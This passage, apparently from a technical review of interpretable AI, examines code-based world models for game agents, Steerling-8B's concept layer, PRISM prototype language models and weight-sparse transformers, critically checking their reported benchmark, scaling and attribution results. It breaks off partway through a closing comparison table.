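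In a separate test, Astra could run code and wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it built separate solvers for navigation, combat and patrols, plus a script that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that all these games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most real tasks.

Later results are harder to rank because they come from two kinds of test, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) distinguishes. In one, systems play hidden games offline, with one GPU and a nine-hour limit. In the other, frontier models play the public games through company services, without standardised verification.

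### Does writing the model as code help?

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared written programs with prose notes. In the system, a language model writes a program that predicts the next screen after each action. The harness replays the game's whole history through the program and reports every wrong prediction, so the language model can revise the program. The language model then sets a goal, and a search inside the program finds a plan. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

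With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Public scores are weak evidence of absolute ability, because these games are easier than the hidden ones and the Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a self-reported 100% on the public games for Tycho, another system with an executable world model. The comparison between Schema and Claude Code is still informative, because both played the same games with the same language model.

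Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full system scored 72.9%. When the language model had to record in prose what it learned, the score fell to 58.8%. The score fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped plans after a wrong prediction. In one game, the agent assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

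Schema reduces the problem that Aguilar Martín identified, because it tests the world model on situations the agent reaches in its own play. But the agent still has to act to discover that its prediction was wrong. In a game this wastes a few moves, but a refund agent might pay a customer twice before discovering that its world model is missing a rule.

### Readable programs with an opaque author

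Some of these programs are short enough for a programmer to review. The main function of AutoHarness's Minesweeper policy has roughly 200 lines, including comments. The policy opens near the centre of the board, marks cells it can prove safe or mined from the visible numbers, and picks the least risky cell when it can't prove any safe. A reviewer would notice that it assumes the board has ten mines, which could distort its guesses on boards with a different number.

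Programs for larger worlds are much longer. Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms. After about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, not counting comments. The version that kept prose notes had 6,133 lines of notes. The code was more compact, but reviewing it would still take a lot of work.

In Lipton's terms, many of these programs are decomposable but not simulatable. A reader can check what each function does, but can't work through hundreds of simulated games to predict a planner's next move. Names and comments can also mislead readers, who rely on them even though they don't affect how the program runs. None of these studies tested whether people could predict the programs' behaviour or find faults in them.

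A pure-code policy written by a language model still counts as interpretable by design, because the code a person reads is the code that chooses the action. The same is true of a tree distilled from a network. Careful review matters more when an opaque model wrote the code. A reviewer can ask a human programmer why a condition is there, but a language model's answer may have little to do with how it produced the code. Tests can also miss a harmful branch that rarely runs, so the reviewer would have to read the whole program.

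The case for transparency is weaker when the language model stays involved. Schema's language model decides what to investigate and rewrites the program during play, so a program that someone approved at step 10 may have changed by step 24. A refund agent could use fixed code for the returns rule and the payment error, which a person could review before the agent handled any claims. The agent would still need a language model to interpret the customer's message.

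## Language models that predict through named concepts

A person can follow the refund agent's whole decision only if they can also follow the language model that reads the customer's message. Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (learned weights), is an attempt to build a language model that predicts through named concepts. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues described it fully in a technical report that August.

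The original concept bottleneck was for classifiers, and other researchers later adapted it to models that generate images or text. Sun and colleagues built bottlenecks into language models in 2025, but they used concepts that ChatGPT had defined for particular datasets. The concepts for a collection of news stories, for example, included "world", "sport", "business" and "technology". Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a model that learns from web text, code and mathematics. Backpack language models, from 2023, cover general text but give each token several unnamed "sense" vectors.

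### How the concept layer works

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and favouring those with high scores. In an ordinary model, the backbone converts the text into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, for each position. The final layer has a list of weights W_y for each token y, and the token's score is the product h·W_y. Steerling's concept layer sits between the backbone and the final layer, and splits the hidden state into three parts:

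h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ  and  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned list of numbers Kᵢ. The second part, û, works the same way for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model develops for itself during training. The leftover, ε, is whatever remains of h. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

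score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Madsen and colleagues call only ε the residual, but the unknown concepts have no names, so they belong to the residual too.

Suppose the model is completing the sentence "The customer's kettle is …", and h has just two numbers, 3 and 1. (In Steerling it has 4,096.) The weights are (1, 1) for "cracked" and (0.5, 1.5) for "fine", which gives scores of 4.0 and 3.0. Two known concepts and one unknown concept are active:

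| Part of the hidden state | Numbers | Adds to "cracked" | Adds to "fine" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "product damage": 0.6 × (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| "customer complaints": 0.3 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| unknown concept: 0.8 × (2, 0.5) | (1.6, 0.4) | 2.0 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| leftover | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

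If these were the only two candidates, "cracked" would have a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73. Setting "product damage" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged would cut the lead of "cracked" to 0.4 and its probability to 0.60. The reader can calculate this without running the model again, so Steerling passes Gao and colleagues' test of causal necessity for its known concepts. However, an unnamed concept contributed as much to the lead of "cracked" as "product damage" did.

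The layer splits the backbone's hidden state into three parts that always add up to the original, so when nobody edits a concept, the finished model predicts exactly what the backbone would have predicted without the layer. An edit takes effect only if the leftover, ε, keeps its old value, because recalculating ε after the edit would cancel the whole change.

After the main training run, the team limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones. This reduces the number of contributions to each prediction, but a 200-token email could still involve 32,000 of them for its chosen tokens. The software therefore adds up each concept's contributions over a passage and ranks the totals.

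### Where the names came from

To build the list of known concepts, Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, each about a paragraph long. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each passage. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, putting tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. It dropped about 17,000 clusters that Mistral rated as incoherent, had Mistral name the others, and merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remained, and Atlas added short lists for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment. The labelling model then applied these labels to 11 billion passages of training text.

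A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. During training, the model therefore combines its activations k₁, k₂, … for all the tokens it has to predict in that passage:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. Training raises this value if the passage has the label, no matter which token supplies the activation. Only a short later phase, with labels for individual tokens, taught the model where in a passage a concept belongs. The ranking for a passage is therefore more reliable than the ranking for a single word.

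Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people saw lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts, but not the concepts' names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the lists on a five-point scale. The names from Atlas averaged 3.98, names that other participants had written averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72.

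This study supports the names as descriptions of the training text, but it didn't examine what each concept does inside the trained model. To test that, the team took the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and had Mistral rate how well they matched the concept's name. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, and 3.81 after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). A rating of 3 means that many of the tokens are off-topic, and 4 means minor noise. Mistral had also written the tags and the names, so its own associations may have raised the ratings.

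A smaller experiment showed that a concept can easily drift from its name. Early in training, the concept layer uses the true labels in place of the model's own activations. With a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the team compared phasing the true labels out completely with continuing to use them half the time. The match between tokens and names stalled near 2.6 when the labels were phased out and reached about 3.7 when they were still used half the time. Benchmark performance was the same either way, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the difference.

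Madsen and colleagues also report an error of 0.002 in detecting known concepts, but this figure is nearly uninformative because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. A model that gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732, regardless of the text, would have an error of about 0.0022.

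Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a better measure, an AUC of 96.2%. This is the chance that a concept that is present scores higher than one that is absent. On average, then, a present concept still scores below 3.8% of the absent ones, or nearly 1,300 concepts, and only the top 32 enter a prediction.

### What stays opaque

The concept layer doesn't explain how Steerling's 32-layer backbone computed the activations. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Their guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much a concept added to a token's score.

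The concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, which leaves out much of what a reader would want to know about an agent's decision. If Steerling wrote "refund approved" for the kettle, a reader might find that "product damage" and "returns policies" contributed most. The same two concepts could easily top the list if the model had misread the delivery date and wrongly refused the refund. The comparison of 12 days with the 30-day limit would happen in the backbone, whereas a decision tree would show it as a condition.

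The unknown concepts are the other large gap. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concept layer with

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

This came to 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. But the formula counts both known and unknown concepts. In the kettle example, the contribution for "cracked" is (1.5 + 2.0) / 4.0 = 87.5%, and only 37.5 of those percentage points come from named concepts. A high contribution therefore doesn't show that people can name the reasons for a prediction.

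The unknown concepts are also broad by design, because training rewards them for reproducing whatever the known concepts leave out of the hidden state. Training also penalises overlap with the known concepts. The measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the last stage of base training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. The named and unnamed parts are therefore harder to separate in the version meant for users. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may change more between a prompt and an assistant's reply than they do within ordinary documents.

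### Is the cost small and fixed?

The most important claim for agents is that adding the concept layer lowers a model's performance by only a small, fixed amount, so interpretable models would keep pace with others as models grow. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called this loss a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained three sizes of two types of language model, with and without the layer, and found that both versions improved with size at nearly the same rate.

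Madsen and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token after another. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, in any order. The team trained both types with and without the concept layer, which makes four families. For each family, they chose four levels of compute C, trained four to six sizes of model at each level, and estimated the lowest loss L* that the family could reach. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text.) They then fitted

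L*(C) = a × C^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate fit estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | α | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
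| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The concept models and the plain models have different values of α, so the gap between them changes as compute grows. Madsen and colleagues describe the change in α as a small, fixed offset, but a fixed percentage penalty would alter only a. The change favours the concept models. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, their loss would fall by an extra 7% for autoregressive models and 12% for diffusion models, and they would eventually overtake the plain models.

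The team doesn't claim that this would happen, and has a good explanation for the steeper slopes. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up 89% of the combined model with the smallest backbone, which has 9.2 million parameters, but only about 4% at 8 billion parameters. The layer therefore holds back small models more than large ones, which makes the improvement look faster than it would be at larger sizes. The results are compatible with a small lasting performance gap, but they can't establish that the gap stays constant.

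The compute range is also narrower than Madsen and colleagues state. They write of three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the levels they list span a factor of about 17 for the plain models and 31 for those with concepts. Four points over such a range don't determine a curve well, as the interval of 0.14 to 2.47 for the last floor shows.

Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept models in the experiment, so its loss tests how well the fitted curves extrapolate. The better of two methods predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means Steerling gave the correct tokens probabilities about 10% lower than predicted. That is a respectable forecast for such a large extrapolation. But it doesn't show how much the concept layer raises the loss at this size, because the team reports no 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without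 the layer.

### The cost of closing the side channel

Any loss of performance from the layer applies to a model that can bypass its concepts through the leftover term, ε. The formula that Ismail and colleagues published in 2025 had no such term, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested that stricter design on models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage, levelled off at about 31% without ε, compared with 36% with it. Guessing would give 25%, so the stricter model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The team kept ε for Steerling, partly because they didn't know how the loss would grow with model size.

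Guide Labs' announcement reports that removing ε from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but that test trained a model without ε from the start, while this one removed ε from a model that had learned with it. Steerling's training had also randomly dropped parts of ε, which probably prepared the model to do without it. Both tests kept the unknown concepts, so neither shows what a language model can do with named concepts alone.

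Adding more concepts could make the model much larger. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and an agent would need many that Atlas lacks, such as "payment status unknown". The known part of the layer stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for each concept, so a million concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling. The team already compresses the unknown concepts about fifteenfold and could try the same with the known ones, though in a small test this compression lowered the concept contribution from about 90% to 80%.

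### Scores beside other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size. The table gives average percentage scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after it. Only four benchmarks are in both sets.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
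| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling trails the average of the six other models by 6.2 points, or about 11%. This is a creditable result, because they all used between 2 and 16 times as much training compute. Steerling leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but it would trail both without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it scored 44.4, compared with 13.1 and 17.4.

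After instruction tuning, the gap is much wider. Among the five other models with scores from before and after tuning, the average lead over Steerling grows from 5.7 to 11.8 points. On the four shared benchmarks, the lead grows from 5.0 to 14.8 points, because the other models gained 10.7 points on average and Steerling gained 0.9. Some of this may come from differences in testing, since the scores come from several reports. LLaDA's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rises from 45.9 to 88.5, which probably reflects a change in how the questions were asked as well as better answers. Without ARC-Challenge, the lead still more than doubles, from 5.9 to 12.7 points.

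LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model and the Guide Labs team based its instruction tuning on LLaDA's. LLaDA scored 10.2 points higher than the Guide Labs model before tuning and 21.1 points higher after.

None of these gaps measures the effect of transparency alone, because Steerling also had less compute and a flawed main training run. Late in that run, the training schedule hid so much of the text that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The data also contained little mathematics and code. A final stage of 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage and raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4, so a better-planned run might well have scored higher with the same concept layer. It is harder to tell why the gap widened after instruction tuning, and that widening matters more for agents because they have to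 follow instructions.

### How far Steerling is from running an agent

Of the reported tests, coding is the closest to agentic work. The base model solved 8.5% of HumanEval and 11.0% of MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, up from 4.9% and 0.4% before the final stage of training. Madsen and colleagues leave both benchmarks out of their comparison with other models. A refund agent needs to write exact commands for the order database and the payment service, not whole programs, but a model that fails about nine in ten short programming problems is unlikely to write those commands reliably.

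Steerling's training didn't prepare it for such commands either. For instruction tuning, the team used the version of a public dataset that excludes tool use. This tuning was supervised, meaning the model learned to imitate example answers. The team didn't follow it with reinforcement learning, which could have rewarded the model for finishing a task. In the main training run, each sequence had 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The messages, order records and tool results from a thirty-step refund could easily be longer.

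Madsen and colleagues describe agents as a possible future use. They suggest that people could monitor the concepts behind an agent's decisions and correct them during a run, and that developers could reward a model for using the right concepts as well as for giving the right answer. Their benchmarks are questions, mathematics problems and short coding tasks, which don't test whether either idea would work over many steps.

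All of these results come from the company that built the model, so they need independent replication. The weights are public, so outsiders can repeat the benchmarks and measure how much of each prediction comes from named concepts. To test the claim that the layer imposes a small fixed penalty, they would have to train matched models with and without it. Training one such model at the largest compute level in the scaling experiment takes about 1/250 of Steerling's compute. Training versions without ε or the unknown concepts would show how much performance depends on these unnamed parts.

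## Language models built on prototypes or sparse weights

Steerling-8B shows which concepts support a word, but not how its backbone activated them. Two other designs make different parts of a language model readable. PRISM, also partly from Guide Labs, builds each prediction from prototypes that a reader can compare with passages of training text. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers make some of the backbone's computation readable, though so far only in small models.

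### From bird prototypes to word prototypes

The bird classifier ProtoPNet has a weight for every pair of prototype and species, 400,000 in total. A language model chooses among tokens instead of species, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes, so copying ProtoPNet's design directly would require about 823 million weights to connect prototypes to tokens. That is more than half the size of the model's backbone, and the model would have to compute with all of these weights for every token.

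Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this cost by making each prototype a list of numbers of the same length as the backbone's hidden state. The model's ordinary final layer can then convert prototypes into token scores. In the largest model this adds 26 million parameters, or 1.7%. PRISM predicts each token as follows:

1. An ordinary transformer backbone, which the design leaves unchanged, converts the text so far into a hidden state z.
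2. The model computes the cosine similarity between z and each prototype p. This is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the k largest (32 in the largest model). These are the activations aᵢ.
4. It multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results. Whatever part of z is still missing is the residual r.

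With W for the final layer, this gives

z = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r

token scores = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

Ley and colleagues call the term Wpᵢ the prototype's signature. It is a fixed list of scores, one per token. Activations are never negative, but a signature can contain negative scores, so an active prototype can make some tokens less likely.

Suppose z is (3, 4) and the final layer's weights for "cracked" are (1, 0.5). A first prototype, (4, 0), has a similarity of 0.6 to z, and a second, (0, 4.5), has a similarity of 0.8. A third, (−3, 0), points away from z, so it adds nothing. The first prototype adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the score for "cracked", and the second adds 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8. The residual, (0.6, 0.4), adds the remaining 0.8, for a total of 5.0.

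As in Steerling, the parts always add up to the original hidden state, even if the prototypes mean nothing, so training has to make the split informative. It does this by minimising four losses together. The first is the usual next-token prediction loss, and the second penalises a large residual. The other two are clustering losses, one pulling each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of text and the other pulling each hidden state towards its most similar prototype.

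Ley and colleagues tested the clustering losses on a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Clustering raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99 and barely changed the prediction loss (1.251, compared with 1.244 without clustering). In a sentence about a birthday cake, the leading prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with clustering, compared with "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without it.

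PRISM's prototypes are centres of clusters. It doesn't replace them with real training examples, as ProtoPNet does, because the same context can continue in many ways and a single example shows only one of them. Instead, the reader sees the training passages closest to each centre. Claude Sonnet 4 named the prototypes afterwards from those passages and the highest-scoring tokens, so the names play no part in the computation.

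### What a reader learns from the prototypes

One TinyStories prompt about a broken thing ends with "can be fixed with a little". The model's candidates for the next word include "bit", "help", "love" and several others. A prototype for common phrases supplies most of the support for "bit". Two others, for practical help and social support, favour "help", and a fourth favours "love", "care" and "kindness". Twelve more prototypes and the residual also contribute.

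In the largest model, many prototypes represent the kind of word that comes next. For example, the prototype labelled "year numbers" is active in a passage about the Great Depression lasting until America entered the Second World War. Its signature ranks 1945 first and 1941, the correct year, second. The prototype explains why the model predicts a year from that period, but other prototypes or the residual must move 1941 above 1945.

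The residual also matters more than its size suggests. On TinyStories, with 16 active prototypes, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, which means the correct tokens' probabilities fell by about 47%. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by 8.1. When the model could use 64 active prototypes, removing the residual lowered the correct tokens' probabilities by only about 18%, but with eight it lowered them by about 61%. A shorter list of prototypes therefore leaves more of the model's predictions unexplained.

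Adding prototypes to a finished model also doesn't give developers the full benefit. When Ley and colleagues attached them to an ordinary TinyStories model and trained it further, prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% in a model that had prototypes from the start.

### Accuracy with the same training

Ley and colleagues trained ordinary models with the same backbone, data and number of tokens, which allows a direct comparison that the Steerling results did not. The table gives the average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average about 36%. It also gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Every model in the table was trained on 10 billion tokens.

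| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model's score | PRISM's score | Ordinary model's perplexity | PRISM's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.2 | 42.9 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.2 | 44.9 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.4 | 45.2 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.9 | 49.0 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.7 | 47.3 | 15.5 | 17.9 |

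Ley and colleagues accurately report that PRISM matches the ordinary models or stays within 2.5 points of them. However, it was ahead in only one of five pairs, by 0.06 points, and its perplexity was worse in all five. On Nemotron-CC, it trailed by 2.35 points, about a sixth of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

The one tie doesn't show that the gap closes as models grow. On FineWeb-Edu, the three smaller PRISM models had 8,192 prototypes with up to 256 active, while the 1.6-billion-parameter model came from a later, stronger run with 16,384 prototypes and 32 active. Better settings could explain the improvement as easily as size. Still, it is encouraging that the best result came from the model with fewer active prototypes.

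Longer training also helped PRISM. Its Nemotron-CC model averaged 49.8% after 50 billion tokens, slightly above the ordinary model's score after 10 billion. The ordinary model would presumably have improved with five times as much data too.

The prototypes take little extra computing. The largest PRISM model trained at 97.3% of the ordinary model's speed and used about 4% more memory. The main drawback is therefore that the model predicts text less well, by a small to moderate amount at these sizes.

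### Tracing a prediction to its training text

PRISM's creators built it mainly for training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples made an output more likely. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but retraining is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. The usual approximation scores each example by

influence = g_query · H⁻¹ g_train

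Here g_train describes how training on the example would change the model's parameters, and g_query describes how those parameters affect the query prediction. The matrix H describes how the loss curves as parameters change together. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly.

PRISM computes the score only for the prototypes' numbers. Each training token directly affects at most k prototypes, so PRISM can store a short record of which ones were active and how strongly. Using these records, it scored TinyStories examples 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a standard approximation for whole networks (Ley and colleagues round this to about 500). Without them, PRISM was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the gain comes from preparing the records in advance.

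This faster score measures only part of a training example's influence. It holds the residual fixed and leaves out how the example shaped the backbone, which determines which prototypes become active. PRISM's rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but EK-FAC is itself an approximation. Ley and colleagues say that comparing the rankings with actual retraining is an important next step.

Their roadmap lists two other gaps that affect agents. The first is that attribution works one token at a time, and it isn't yet known whether scores for single tokens combine sensibly into scores for whole documents. An agent's refund decision, for example, may depend on hundreds of tokens. The second is that the prototypes sit only at the output, so a reader can't see what earlier computation activated them. So far, Ley and colleagues have only proposed putting prototypes inside the backbone.

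### Setting most weights to zero

Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the backbone itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. (Gao, Meng and colleagues, who proposed the causal-necessity test, are a different group.) A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each entry in the list is called a channel. Neurons read some of a token's channels and write to others, while attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every channel, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

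The team trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations.

To test whether such models are easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. In each one, the model reads some Python and chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for a circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that can do it:

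1. Attach an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes a channel.
2. Freeze every switched-off node at its average value over the training text.
3. Train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

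The circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Deleting each circuit while keeping the rest of the model caused performance on the task to collapse.

### How the model closes a string

In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with a double one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

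1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first layer detects that a string has begun. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. When the model has to close the string, an attention head in a later layer looks back for a token where the first neuron was active. This leads it to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position. A positive value raises the score for a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

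A programmer could write this rule in one line, but the model learned it without being given it, and Gao and colleagues could read it from the weights of the backbone itself.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but this task uses only nine of them, so understanding the circuit doesn't fully explain what these components do. Some nodes have one consistent meaning across the training text, but others don't.

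Interpreting circuits by hand also takes a lot of work. The team interpreted three, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly a researcher-day. They were confident about how the model closes strings and reasonably confident about how it counts brackets. For the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they describe the algorithm they believe the model uses.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

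The bracket circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Channels mark each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that signal over all the tokens so far. A second head then detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Gao and colleagues realised that an average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it falls as other tokens are added. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in its first ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two brackets. If the list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

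When the team tried longer lists, the complete sparse model failed as predicted. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake, so the flaw wasn't unique to sparse models. The team also used the circuit to cause the opposite error. Adding unmatched opening brackets to a code comment raised the average and made the sparse model close two brackets after a flat list.

This is some of the best evidence that reading part of a language model can reveal a failure before anyone observes it. The SCoBot's decision tree did something similar for Pong, but the researchers there could start from named objects, while the researchers here had to work out what each channel meant.

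Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of whether the explanation is complete. Freezing unused nodes at their averages shows that the circuit can do the task when those nodes are constant. Causal scrubbing instead replaces their values with ones they take on other text. It also swaps values that should be equivalent according to the explanation. Performance should survive both changes.

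### Why sparse models stay small

A weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary one of comparable ability.

Much of the inefficiency of sparse weights comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible circuits. Gao and colleagues suggest several improvements, but argue that even specialised chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as solid blocks. They conclude that sparse-weight models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

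Size is a separate problem, because the team found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the whole model larger improves both its ability and its readability. Training on more text made the models better at prediction but generally made their circuits larger. The team also thinks more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

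One way around these limits is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. In a test on four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark, even though the string had opened with a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

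The team suggests building bridges for narrow but important behaviours such as deception or refusal. The frontier model would still perform the task, and the sparse model would explain its behaviour post hoc. The explanation would be faithful only to the extent that the bridges matched the sparse model's computation to the frontier model's.

### Follow-up work on single weights and finished models

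Other researchers have examined the sparse models that OpenAI released. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people could understand individual weights without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those tokens. For example, setting one weight in OpenAI's model to zero changed its predictions most at the words "import" and "from".

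To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. It also had to apply to at most half of all tokens, and the strictest version of the test required reliable results on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed the strictest test |
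|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The sparse models are clearly more readable by this measure, but at least 85% of their working weights lack a reliable short description. The true share of understandable weights could be higher, because the Python functions can test for nearby tokens but not for meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful description identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

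Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from the beginning. They take a weight matrix W from a finished model and approximate it as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can rank the units and delete them as they would other nodes in a circuit. Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small with such decompositions gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, close to the 3.45 of a model that Yan and colleagues trained to be sparse from the start. The decomposition used about 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training.

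This is a large saving, but both models kept about a third of their weights, while OpenAI's sparsest models kept about one in 1,000. The result therefore doesn't show that decomposition can produce circuits as simple as the one for closing strings. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices.

A decomposed model could count as partly interpretable by design if a developer ran it in place of the original. Otherwise, the decomposition is a post-hoc explanation of the original, and its error grows as researchers replace more matrices.

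### Choosing between the two designs

| | PRISM | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
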